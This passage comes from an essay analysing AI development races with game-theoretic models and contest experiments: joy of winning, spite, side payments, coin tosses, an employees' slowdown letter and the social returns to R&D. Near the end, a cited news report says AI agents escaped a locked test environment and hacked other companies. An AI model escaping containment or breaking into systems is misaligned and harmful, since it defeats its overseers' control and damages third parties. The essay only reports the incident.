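
Joy of winning raises *v*, the value of victory in Polborn's condition for how far players will loosen the restraints on a dangerous technology:

*r* · [(*n* − 1)/*n*²] · [*v* / (1 + *v*/*n*)] ≤ ε(*x*)

The left side measures the temptation to loosen restraints further, and the right side is the survival elasticity.

With two players, a decisiveness of 2 and a *v* of 0.5, the left side is 0.20. If joy of winning makes victory worth 72% more, the increase needed to explain the median overspending rate in Sheremeta's review, *v* rises to 0.86 and the left side to 0.30. Players then keep loosening their restraints until loosening them another 1% would cut the chance of survival by 0.30%, rather than 0.20%.

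To turn this into a probability of catastrophe, Polborn assumes that risk rises in proportion to *x*. If *L* is the left side of the condition, the probability in the best equilibrium is

*L* / (1 + *L*)

The predicted risk of catastrophe is 16.7% without joy of winning and 23.1% with it, an increase of about two-fifths. Spending in a lottery contest would rise by 72%. The risk rises less because a catastrophe would remove the chance of winning, so players who love winning have more to lose from one. With two players and a decisiveness of 2, the risk stays below 50% however much they love winning.

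The increase would be smaller still if much of the overspending were a mistake. If joy of winning explains only the 13% that remained among the best-informed participants in Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton's lottery contest, the risk rises from 16.7% to 18.1%. Both calculations assume that joy of winning grows with the prize instead of being a fixed sum.

Players spend nothing to loosen restraints in this model, so they can be reckless without overspending. Polborn also discusses a version in which *x* is a costly investment in the dangerous technology, and anything that makes players invest more also makes a catastrophe more likely. That version is closer to AI development if dangerous capabilities come mainly from buying more chips.

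### The keenest developer

Polborn's condition depends on the *v* of whoever values winning most, so the average participant's joy of winning is the wrong figure to use. A few people like the 4% of students who spent the most on a worthless prize in Boosey and Brown's experiment barely change average spending in a lottery contest, but one of them is enough to determine the level of danger in Polborn's model.

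This weakens Polborn's finding that a race between two players is more dangerous than a race between many. Suppose each developer's leader has a 10% chance of having a *v* of 2 and otherwise has a *v* of 0.5. The table shows the probability of catastrophe at a decisiveness of 2.

| Developers | Every leader has *v* = 0.5 | Each has a 10% chance of *v* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| 5 | 12.7% | 20.3% |

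Going from two developers to five makes the race safer if all leaders are equally keen to win. This advantage disappears if some leaders are much keener than others, because the chance that at least one developer has such a leader rises from 19% to 41%.

Mistakes have a similar effect. If developers chose *x* at random between 0 and 100, the average choice would be 50 however many there were, but the highest would average 67 with two developers and 83 with five. High and low mistakes offset each other in average spending. But if the most reckless choice determines the danger, one developer's excess caution doesn't offset another's recklessness.

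The developer with the strongest drive to win matters less if the total danger is the sum of what each developer adds, as in one version of Gan's model. A reckless company then increases the danger only by its own share and whatever its rivals add in response.

A firm may race because it overestimates how much its rival wants to win. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that would each like to stop developing if the other stopped too. Each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when neither firm is that type. At moderate levels of suspicion, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. A chief executive who cultivates a reputation for winning at any cost could therefore make a race more dangerous, even if the reputation is false.

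### Spite and the dread of losing

Spite corresponds most closely to enmity (*e*) in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a disaster is worth 0 to a team and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*. If a team gains nothing from a rival's success, *e* is 1. If the team is also spiteful and subtracts a fraction *a* of its rival's payoff from its own, a rival's success is worth −*a* to it, and *e* rises to 1 + *a*. A disaster leaves both teams with 0, so the spiteful team would prefer a disaster to losing.

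Armstrong and colleagues mention teams with this much hatred but leave them out of their analysis. We can still apply their formula for teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. With two teams and µ = 2, the probability of disaster is zero when *e* is 1, and adding spite of 0.3 raises it to 23%.

Joy of winning would have no effect in the same example. A team that values its own success at 1.72 instead of 1 gains more by winning, but it also loses more if it wins with an unsafe system, and the two changes cancel. Joy of winning does have an effect when a rival's success is better than a disaster. If a rival's success is worth 0.5, the same joy of winning has the same effect as raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.71.

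The reason people overspend therefore matters, even when it doesn't change how much they spend. The next table adds each motive to Polborn's model, again with two players, a decisiveness of 2 and a *v* of 0.5. Within each column, every motive has the strength that would raise spending in a lottery contest by the same percentage.

| Motive | Risk of catastrophe if spending would rise by 30% | Risk if spending would rise by 72% |
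|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 17% |
| Joy of winning | 20% | 23% |
| Dread of losing | 22% | 29% |
| Spite | 27% | 55% |

Dread of losing is more dangerous than joy of winning because it makes surviving without victory less attractive. It does not make a catastrophe that kills everyone less attractive, since nobody would be left to feel beaten. Spite adds another reason for recklessness because the catastrophe also harms the rival.

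The figures for spite assume that people resent a rival's survival as much as they resent a rival's prize. That is a big assumption, because someone who would pay a dollar to cost an opponent two may not want the opponent dead. If spite applies only to the prize, it has the same effect as dread. Even then, contest experiments can't show which row of the table applies, because joy of winning and dread of losing produce identical spending.

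Enmity is also dangerous in other models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that can deploy a new technology now or wait until they understand it better. Most changes in the model can either raise or lower the risk of disaster. For example, making the technology safer can raise the risk by encouraging states to deploy a more powerful version. But greater enmity either raises the risk or has no effect.

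How much a stronger drive to win raises the risk depends on the race. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, another preliminary draft, extend Armstrong and colleagues' model to races in which the best-performing team doesn't always win. They find that enmity does more harm when a small lead is likely to decide the race. It also does more harm when safety depends partly on the loser's precautions, since each team then has less reason to take its own.

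### Extra money without extra danger

Unlike a stronger drive to win, extra money changes what developers can afford rather than what they want. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources lower the risk only when there are few firms. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments could therefore both limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they have room to pursue safety as well as capability.

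In the main scenario of Gan's model, companies devote 5% of their computing power to safety research. If every company devoted 25% and still raced, Gan calculates that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the effect of a common rule on speed. Safety spending has diminishing returns in the model because Gan assumes that half of what companies learn about safety at the 5% level needs no dedicated computing power, and that quadrupling the safety share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast.

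A company that overspends because its leaders love winning is unlikely to put the extra money into safety unless customers or regulators reward it for doing so, while one that overspends because it has too much money might fund both capabilities and safety. The overspending rate would be the same in either case.

### An experiment with safe and unsafe development

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave people a direct choice between speed and safety. Their main analysis covers 338 people recruited online. Each participant played a company racing one other participant for "technological supremacy."

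In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points each round, as the table shows.

| Your choice | Rival's choice | Your points | Rival's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 |

Unsafe development paid 1.4 points more in every round, whatever the rival did. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each.

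Unsafe choices also created a risk that a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in a third of the rounds had a 30% risk of a setback. Losers faced no such risk. After each round, players saw both sides' choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

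In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, if both players always choose safe development, they tie, and each receives 50 points from the prize and nine from the rounds, for a total of 59. If both always choose unsafe development, they also tie, with 50 + 18 = 68 points each, but each has only a 10% chance of keeping those points, so the expected payoff is 6.8. The table gives the expected payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round.

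| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | Always safe against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, speed and safety hardly conflict, because both players earn slightly more if both are unsafe. At 60% and 90%, they earn much more if both stay safe.

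Staying safe in every round is still not an equilibrium, because a rival can exploit it. A rival who chooses unsafe development in only one of the nine rounds finishes half a step ahead. At a maximum risk of 90%, the rival's risk is only 10%, so their expected payoff is 99 points instead of 59. A player who wants to stay safe needs some way to respond to a rival's unsafe choices.

### Unsafe choices compared with equilibrium

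Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round onwards, participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choices in a separate test with simple gambles didn't predict how they played the race.

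The experimenters added the version with a 10% maximum later, after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model's predictions. Participants in that version chose unsafe development 64% of the time, significantly more than in the other two. But the three groups took part at different times, and their make-up differed. South Africans were 69% of the group with a 10% maximum and 23% of the group with a 60% maximum. Nationality didn't significantly predict unsafe choices, but the comparison is still weaker than one between randomly assigned groups.

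To find the equilibrium, Fernández Domingos and Han considered four strategies. A player could always be safe, always be unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival's previous choice, or start unsafe and then copy it.

| Maximum risk | Equilibrium | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Actual unsafe choices, from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always unsafe, or start unsafe and copy | 100% | 64% |
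| 60% | Always unsafe, or start unsafe and copy | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | Start safe and copy | 0% | 56% |

The equilibrium changes when the winner's risk of losing everything is 90%, because losing the race is then better than winning it. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who starts safe and then copies its rival stays half a step behind. In a nine-round race, this player loses the prize but keeps 16.6 points for certain, while the winner's expected score is only 11.8 points because of the 90% risk.

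People were therefore much less reckless than the equilibrium predicts at two levels of risk and much more reckless at the third. If they had behaved rationally apart from a strong desire to win, they would have been at least as reckless as the equilibrium predicts in all three versions. The results look more like confusion, since someone who tossed a coin in every round would choose unsafe development half the time, whatever the risk.

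Random mistakes probably don't explain all of the unsafe choices. At a maximum risk of 90%, participants chose unsafe development slightly more than half the time, although in equilibrium they would never have chosen it. The certain extra 1.4 points in each round may have tempted them. They may also have disliked the idea of deliberately coming second, which would fit joy of winning or dread of losing. Fernández Domingos and Han didn't measure either motive.

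In the best-fitting version of a model in which successful strategies spread by imitation, payoffs had little influence on which strategy people adopted. Someone comparing two strategies would choose the one that earned 50 points more only about 62% of the time. The participants apparently gave payoffs limited attention or had trouble working them out.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. In a logistic regression that simply added the players' previous choices and their positions in the race, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.4 (coefficient 0.86). In the most detailed regression, it multiplied the odds by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.61) for players who had just chosen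 safe development.

If people in a race copy their rivals, one reckless decision could lead the others to be reckless too. Copying is also common in experiments on cooperation, where people tend to cooperate with those who cooperated last time, so it needn't come from a desire to win. It could also make a race safer, because participants copied safe choices too.

However, the copying may be weaker than these figures suggest, because some pairs may have been more prone to unsafe choices than others throughout the race. The regression that the experimenters had planned in advance allowed for such differences and gave a coefficient of only 0.28, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

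The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is less certain. In the most detailed regression, when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step further behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3 (the coefficient for being one step further ahead was −0.30, *p* = 0.048). Adding up the regression's coefficients gives the effect in the other cases.

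| Previous round | Coefficient for being one step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.30 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −0.08 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +0.17 |
| Both unsafe | +0.21 |

A player who had just chosen unsafe development was, if anything, more likely to choose it again when ahead. One reason may be that players who prefer unsafe development tend to get ahead by choosing it. The experimenters tried to control for this by including each player's first choice. Without that control, even the coefficient in the first row was not significant (−0.24, *p* = 0.11). They caution that none of these figures isolates the effect of one round's choice on the next, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

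### The missing comparison with a lone developer

The experiment can't show that competition made people reckless, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe development earned 1.4 more points per round even without the prize, so some people might have chosen it without a rival. A version in which a lone player had to reach a target would help separate the appeal of the extra points from the pressure of the race.

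The harm also fell only on the person who took the risk, and only if that person won or tied. In most models of AI races, a catastrophe hurts everyone. Shared harm could make people more careful, because they might feel responsible for others and because losing would no longer protect them. It could also make them less careful, because holding back alone gives no protection from a shared catastrophe, whereas a player in the experiment who stayed safe and lost was out of danger.

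The harm was private, which gave a spiteful player an unusual reason to hold back. If that player left the prize to an unsafe rival, only the rival risked the setback. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether spite leads to shared disasters.

### Risk-taking in tournaments

A contestant who is behind can have a good reason to gamble, even without any special desire to win. Suppose two people compete on points and one is 10 behind before the last round. Each can keep their score or toss a coin to gain or lose 20. If the leader keeps their score, the follower loses by doing the same but wins half the time by tossing the coin. The toss gains the follower no points on average, but it improves their chance of winning the prize, which depends on rank.

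People often respond to this incentive. Fernández Domingos and Han report that participants in earlier tournament experiments often took greater risks when this improved their relative performance, when they had little chance of winning, or when the winner took more of the reward. The results also depended on gender, earlier wins and losses, and details of the rules. The coin-toss argument can't explain the risks that finance professionals took in Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel's study, because their ranking didn't affect their pay. Concern for rank can evidently make people take risks that money alone would not justify.

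Risk-taking and spending may peak at different stages of a race. In Kassab and Xie's patent-race experiment, people invested most when they were level. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the most dangerous competitor can be slightly behind. A state far behind has little hope of winning and doesn't gamble. A state slightly behind, if it is hostile enough to its rival, deploys technology it doesn't understand well, and the risk falls if it catches up. But if enmity is only moderate, the state behind waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. Someone who tracks only spending could therefore miss the riskiest period of an AI race, when a company or country has fallen slightly behind and no longer expects to gain from caution.

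### Arms races

Arms-race experiments also measure spending and harm separately, because participants first pay for weapons and then decide whether to use them. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2021) had pairs of participants perform a task for money over several rounds and let both spend money on weapons. Whoever had more weapons could pay to strike the other, which destroyed almost all of the victim's ability to earn and left them unable to strike back.

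Even a player who wanted only to earn money in peace had a reason to buy weapons, because falling behind left them exposed to attack. The experimenters found that a balance of power was effective in keeping the peace. Deterrence was stronger when players couldn't see each other's weapons, presumably because nobody could be sure of having more. Ignorance also makes races safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but there it does so by lowering the return on cutting corners.

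More weapons can even encourage restraint. In *The Costs of Conflict*, participants chose how much to invest in arms and then whether to cooperate or fight, and they interacted repeatedly. In some versions of the experiment, a fight destroyed the same amount however heavily armed the players were. In others, it destroyed more when they had more arms, and cooperation was nearly a third higher in these versions.

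These results apply best to deliberate uses of AI, such as a cyberattack by one state on another, because fear of retaliation can deter a government from attacking but can't prevent accidents. If the main danger is that a developer loses control of its own system, balanced capabilities offer no such protection. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two evenly matched teams that know each other's capabilities take no precautions.

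## Whether rivals can agree to spend less

Contestants would earn more in total if they all spent less. Overspending reduces their earnings, so people who overspend have even more to gain from an agreement. Most contest experiments give participants no way to make one. When experimenters let participants talk, offer money or toss a coin, many pairs avoided the contest, but many others competed even though both would have done better to settle.

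### Talk between rivals and talk within teams

Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2012), in *Communication and Efficiency in Competitive Coordination Games*, studied a *weakest-link contest* between two groups, in which a group's chance of winning depends on whichever member spends least. Talk between the groups made competition less destructive and raised earnings. In a 2013 review, Sheremeta described the result more strongly, writing that contestants who could talk to their rivals usually spent close to nothing. Restraint may be unusually easy in this kind of contest, because one member who spends little limits the whole group's effective spending.

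Talk within each group raised spending. *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games* (Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang, 2015) explains why. In the experiment, groups of three competed for a prize of 60 per member. Anything a member spends above the lowest contribution in the group is wasted, so members who can't talk may settle on any amount from 0 to 15. Suppose both groups settle on 8 per member, which gives everyone an expected gain of 22. If only one group can talk, its members can agree to spend 14 each, the most profitable response to 8. Their expected gain rises to 24, while their rivals' falls to 14. If both groups can talk, both end up spending 15 per member, and everyone's expected gain is only 15.

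Both groups would do better if neither group's members could talk among themselves, but almost all groups voted to allow it. Members wrote more often about competing and winning than about cooperating, and groups that sent more of these competitive messages spent more.

Discussion lowered spending in Sheremeta and Zhang's two-person teams, but those teams made a single joint decision, so it mainly helped them notice mistakes. In the weakest-link contest, poor coordination had kept spending down, and discussion let spending rise by improving coordination. A government could similarly intensify an international race if it helps its own AI companies work together without also talking to rival governments.

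### Paying a rival to stand aside

Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, let one player offer the other money before a contest for a prize of 60. The 104 students played 30 rounds, with a new opponent each time. In one version the offer was binding, so a rival who accepted it gave up the prize. A rival who can expect to earn 15 from the contest should accept anything above that, so the proposer should offer about 15 and keep 45. In the non-binding version, the rival could take the money and fight anyway. In theory the rival would always do this, so the proposer should offer nothing.

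When no offers were possible, students spent 29.3 each, almost twice the equilibrium amount of 15. Each pair's joint earnings averaged 1.4, when they could have shared 60. Binding offers prevented 68% of contests and raised joint earnings to 42.8. Non-binding offers prevented only 14% of contests and raised joint earnings to 18.7.

Students rejected about a third of the binding offers, even though the average rejected offer was 23.3 and students who fought in this version earned about 3.5 on average. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some enjoyed winning, or resented an unequal split proposed by someone chosen at random. Students who made low offers also tended to reject offers when the roles were reversed, so some may have preferred to fight. Others may not have realised how little fighting would earn them.

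Most of the benefit of non-binding offers came from contests that still took place. Students spent 24.0 each in those contests instead of 29.3, although the difference was marginally significant. Spending was lower when the rival had accepted the money and fought anyway than when the rival had turned it down. A friendly offer may have calmed both sides, or the people who accepted offers may have been less aggressive to begin with.

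### Tossing a coin

Rivals can use a coin toss to decide who gets a prize they can't split. In *When Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) offered a binding toss to pairs of players of unequal strength competing for a prize of 100. Each unit the stronger player spent was worth 1.5 of the weaker player's units in some pairs and four in others. If either player refused the toss, they fought for the prize.

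At 1.5 to 1, the stronger player can expect 36 from the contest and should prefer the coin toss, which is worth 50. At 4 to 1, the contest is worth 64 to the stronger player, who should refuse the toss. The switch comes at a ratio of about 2.4, as it does in Corchón's analysis when players value the prize differently. In the experiment, pairs avoided 60% of contests at 1.5 to 1, where the predicted rate was 100%, and 37% at 4 to 1, where the predicted rate was zero. Weaker players nearly always agreed to the toss, so contests usually happened because the stronger player refused it.

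Overspending may explain some of the unexpected agreement at 4 to 1. At the average spending in pairs without a coin, the stronger player could expect about 57 from fighting, only 7 more than from the toss.

Unequal rivals could also agree to toss a weighted coin. When the strength ratio is 4 to 1, both sides do better than in the equilibrium contest if the stronger player's chance of winning the toss is between 64% and 96%. But if the stronger side gets better odds, each side has a reason to build up its strength before negotiating. Kimbrough and Sheremeta warn that their predictions for side payments might also change if players could arm before bargaining. AI developers are already building up their strength, so the prospect of a deal that rewards whoever is ahead could speed up the race until they sign it.

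In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) tested whether rivals would let a non-binding coin toss decide who won a prize of 100. The 198 participants were equally strong and kept the same opponent for 30 rounds. The loser of the toss could reject the result and fight for the prize, and in theory would always do better by fighting. Yet when the toss was automatic, 58% of losers accepted the result. The table compares the three experiments.

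| Way to settle | Binding? | Opponent | Contests avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Yes | New each round | 68% |
| Payment | No | New each round | 14% |
| Coin toss, strengths 1.5 to 1 | Yes | Same for 15 rounds | 60% |
| Coin toss, strengths 4 to 1 | Yes | Same for 15 rounds | 37% |
| Coin toss, automatic | No | Same for 30 rounds | 54% |
| Coin toss, free to join | No | Same for 30 rounds | 41% |
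| Coin toss, 5 each to join | No | Same for 30 rounds | 20% |

Non-binding coin tosses probably worked better than non-binding payments because the same people met again. Someone who accepts a loss in one round can hope that the rival will do the same in the next. The experiments also differed in other ways that might explain the result. Facing the same rival repeatedly doesn't seem to be enough without some way to settle, since it had no significant effect on overspending in Sheremeta's review of 30 studies. If reciprocity is the reason, non-binding agreements between AI developers have a poor chance if a single breakthrough could decide the race, but a better one when everyone expects many more rounds of competition.

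Charging people to join the toss cut the share of rounds in which both players joined from 71% to 26%. But when both paid, they kept to the result 76% of the time, compared with 58% when joining was free. The fee discouraged people who would not have kept to the result, and paying it showed the other player some good faith. An AI developer that paid for outside inspections of its data centres might likewise be a more reliable partner than one that only expressed support for a slowdown.

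### A low default

Rival groups couldn't communicate, but Sylwestrzak hoped the default contribution of one token would give them a shared starting point for spending less. The table shows how the default affected spending and how often participants chose the maximum of 1,000 tokens.

| Contest between groups of three | Group spending without default | Group spending with default | Choices of the maximum, without and with default |
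|---|---|---|---|
| Groups share the prize | 1,466 | 1,176 | 17% and 13% |
| One group wins everything | 1,371 | 1,681 | 7% and 23% |

Sylwestrzak suggests that the low default of one token anchored people's choices when groups shared the prize, but led them to outbid each other when one group took everything. However, participants chose exactly one token only 8% of the time when groups shared the prize and 4% of the time when one group took everything. Each condition had only eight to eleven pairs of competing groups, so a few aggressive pairs could account for much of the difference. The experiment gives little reason to expect that AI developers would follow a recommended spending limit, especially if they thought one of them would take the whole market.

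### More than two parties

These settlement experiments all had two sides, while an agreement on AI would need more. Suppose five identical players compete for a prize of 100, and each can expect a gain of 4 in equilibrium. A player who wanted to buy out the other four might have to pay more than 4 each, or 16 in total, because once three have accepted, the last one faces a single opponent and can expect 25 from fighting. Every rival therefore has a reason to hold out, and if all four demand 25, the payments would use up the whole prize.

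Agreements that need everyone's consent also fail more often as the number of parties grows. If each party accepts a given proposal 80% of the time, independently of the others, two parties both accept it 64% of the time and five parties all accept it 33% of the time.

Even two parties need some way to detect cheating. Suppose they agree to spend 5 each on a prize of 100 in every round, which gives each an expected gain of 45. If one secretly spends 17, its expected gain rises to about 60. If the other finds out and both return to equilibrium spending, the cheat's expected gain falls to 25 a round. Cheating once therefore lowers a party's total expected gain if it is caught and at least one more round follows, but cheating that stays hidden until the race ends always raises it. Laboratory contestants who could choose mostly kept their spending private, and AI developers could likewise hide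 research and training from their rivals.

### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they want the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. The statement describes companies and countries as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories ask for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting a deliberate pace. They do not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

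Signing the letter therefore commits nobody to spend less. In a laboratory contest the letter would count as talk, and much of it is addressed to a government instead of a rival. But the signatories are asking for a way to hold people to an agreement, which is what made side payments effective in Kimbrough and Sheremeta's experiment.

In another nonbinding statement, which thezvi also quotes, OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. It said that the world may need to slow the pace "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to help develop the means to do so.

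According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training. A pause delays a company's work, much as the entry fee cost participants money, so it is better evidence of willingness to slow down than a statement that the company would do so in some circumstances. But OpenAI was responding to its own security failure, not offering to hold back if its rivals did.

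Axios' comparison with a prisoner's dilemma implies that talk alone should fail, because each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone held back. Developers might instead prefer to hold back as long as everyone else does, in which case they mainly need assurance that the others will. Hassabis and Amodei's conditional support for a pause is compatible with either case, because even a company that planned to keep racing in secret would want its rivals to pause.

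Companies that agree to hold back research or products may be violating competition law, in which case no court would enforce their agreement. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that the non-binding version of their experiment models this situation. By that comparison, a private deal to slow AI is more like the non-binding offers, which prevented 14% of contests, than the binding ones, which prevented 68%, although developers who expect to meet again might do better. Companies could also disguise payments to one another as technology-sharing agreements, a possibility Kimbrough and Sheremeta mention for collusion in general.

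A government could make a limit legal and binding for the companies it regulates, but not for rivals abroad. Countries face the same commitment problem, and Kimbrough and colleagues think it may help explain the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The signatories asked for an international effort, which addresses this difficulty, but an agreement would still need a way to check compliance and a reason for each country to stay in.

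### Whether a common limit favours the leaders

A call to slow down can also benefit the companies already ahead. Kimbrough and Sheremeta give an example from the drug industry, where the owner of an expiring patent has an incentive to pay a generic drug maker to delay selling a cheaper version. Both companies gain, and patients pay more. A limit on AI development could similarly protect the leaders from newcomers and leave customers with weaker or more expensive products.

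However, a limit that helps the leader can also help its existing rivals. In the contest for a prize of 100 between players with strengths of 4 to 1, each spends 16 in equilibrium, and their expected gains are 64 and 4 respectively. If a rule caps spending at 8 each, their odds of winning stay the same but each saves 8, so their expected gains rise to 72 and 12. Both would also benefit from greater safety. In Gan's model, a common rule on speed makes catastrophe far less likely.

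The cap is less attractive to a weaker company that could catch up. If it caught up and the race continued without a cap, it could expect 25 instead of 12, so it should oppose the cap if catching up costs less than 13. A company that the cap keeps out of the market gains only safety.

A leader's support for a limit that preserves its lead is therefore weak evidence that it is acting for the public good, even if the limit would benefit everyone. Support for a limit that lets rivals catch up would be stronger evidence, because the leader would be giving up some of its advantage. In the coin-toss experiment, most of the players who refused an even chance were those with the advantage.

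## Whether heavy AI spending is waste

A limit on spending saves society money only if that spending is waste. In a laboratory contest, all spending is waste because it buys only a better chance of winning. AI companies' money also buys data centres, models and knowledge. Economists who study research generally conclude that companies do too little of it, so a race could bring spending closer to what is best for society.

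### Research that benefits other firms

A company that makes a discovery rarely keeps all the benefit, because other firms learn from it without paying. Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, estimated that the best amount of research and development (R&D) for society is at least two to four times the actual amount.

In a working paper, Jones and Williams (1997) reviewed studies that compared research spending with productivity growth across industries. The estimated return averaged about 28% a year counting only benefits within the industry that did the research, and nearly 100% when also counting benefits to industries that used its products. The stock market had returned about 7% a year after inflation. In their model, doubling research's share of the economy halves the return, so that share would have to quadruple to bring the return from 28% down to 7%.

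A company's own return is a poor measure of what society gains, because some of its profit comes from customers it takes from rivals. To separate this effect from the spread of knowledge, *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) measured how much American firms overlapped in the fields of their patents and in the industries where they sold. Many pairs of firms were close by one measure but not the other, so the two effects could be estimated separately. The paper found that society's return, before subtracting the cost of research, was at least twice the company's.

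Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2015. The table lists their estimates.

| Effect of additional research | Company's return | Society's return |
|---|---|---|
| The company produces more | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| The company takes business from rivals | 10.1% | 0 |
| Firms with similar technology produce more | 0 | 54.2% |
| Total | 13.6% | 57.7% |

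About three-quarters of the company's return comes at rivals' expense, as it would in a contest. Society still gains about four times as much as the company does. The same calculation with the 2013 estimates gives returns of 20.7% for the company and 55.0% for society.

These figures are rough because Lucking and colleagues assume that all firms are alike in size, research and links to other firms, and that the relationships they estimate are causal. When they used changes in research tax credits to test causation, the effect of related research on firms' market value fell by two-thirds, but its effect on productivity, which determines society's return in the table, did not fall. According to *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, studies using quite different methods also typically find large social returns.

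### Why AI spending may be different

Most of the money in the AI race goes on data centres and chips, which wear out or become obsolete and don't spread to other firms as knowledge does. Lucking and colleagues follow the economist Zvi Griliches in arguing that knowledge loses value for its owner as rivals copy it, but loses little or no value for society. An ageing chip, by contrast, loses value for everyone. If a chip costs $100 and is worth running for only four years, it has to earn $25 a year to recover its price. If it lasts eight years, it has to earn $12.50 a year.

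Rival companies may also duplicate each other's work by training similar models on similar data. Jones and Williams allow for duplication with a number λ, where doubling research multiplies the flow of new ideas by 2 to the power λ. At λ = 1 there is no duplication, and at λ = 0.5 twice as much research produces only 41% more ideas. The ratio of optimal to actual research is

*R* / [*i* − (1 − λ) · *g*]

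where *R* is the estimated return, *i* is the return on other investments and *g* is the economy's growth rate. With *R* at 28%, *i* at 7% and no duplication, the ratio is 4. With λ = 0.5 and growth of 2%, it is 4.7.

Duplication raises the ratio because *R* measures what research achieved after any duplication. The 28% therefore already includes the loss, leaving only a small gain from having ideas early, since duplication makes new ideas more expensive as research grows. This answers the objection for research as a whole, but not for AI. If AI companies duplicate more work than the industries in the earlier studies did, their *R* could be well below 28%.

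The harm from accidents could outweigh the benefits. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. At that value, raising the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.02 percentage points would cost a population of about 340 million roughly $680 billion. Nobody knows whether a year of AI spending raises the risk by that much, and companies have little reason to find out because they bear only a tiny part of such a cost.

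Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk from AI would be justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations were given no weight. Society may therefore be spending too much on making AI more capable and too little on making it safe, even if research in general is underfunded.

### Political money and pay-to-bid auctions

Outside the laboratory, people seem to spend remarkably little in one well-studied contest and far too much in another.

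In 1972, Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns spent about $200 million, while hundreds of billions of dollars in public spending and regulatory costs were at stake. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found a similar gap three decades later.

| Industry | Campaign contributions in 2000 | What was at stake |
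|---|---|---|
| Defence | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies (1999) |
| Crops | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports |
| Dairy | $1.3 million | Almost $1 billion in price supports (2002 law) |

A contract is worth less to a defence company than its price, because the company has to do the work. But even if only 5% of the $134 billion was profit, contributions came to 0.2% of that profit. Two evenly matched players in a lottery contest would together spend 50% of the prize.

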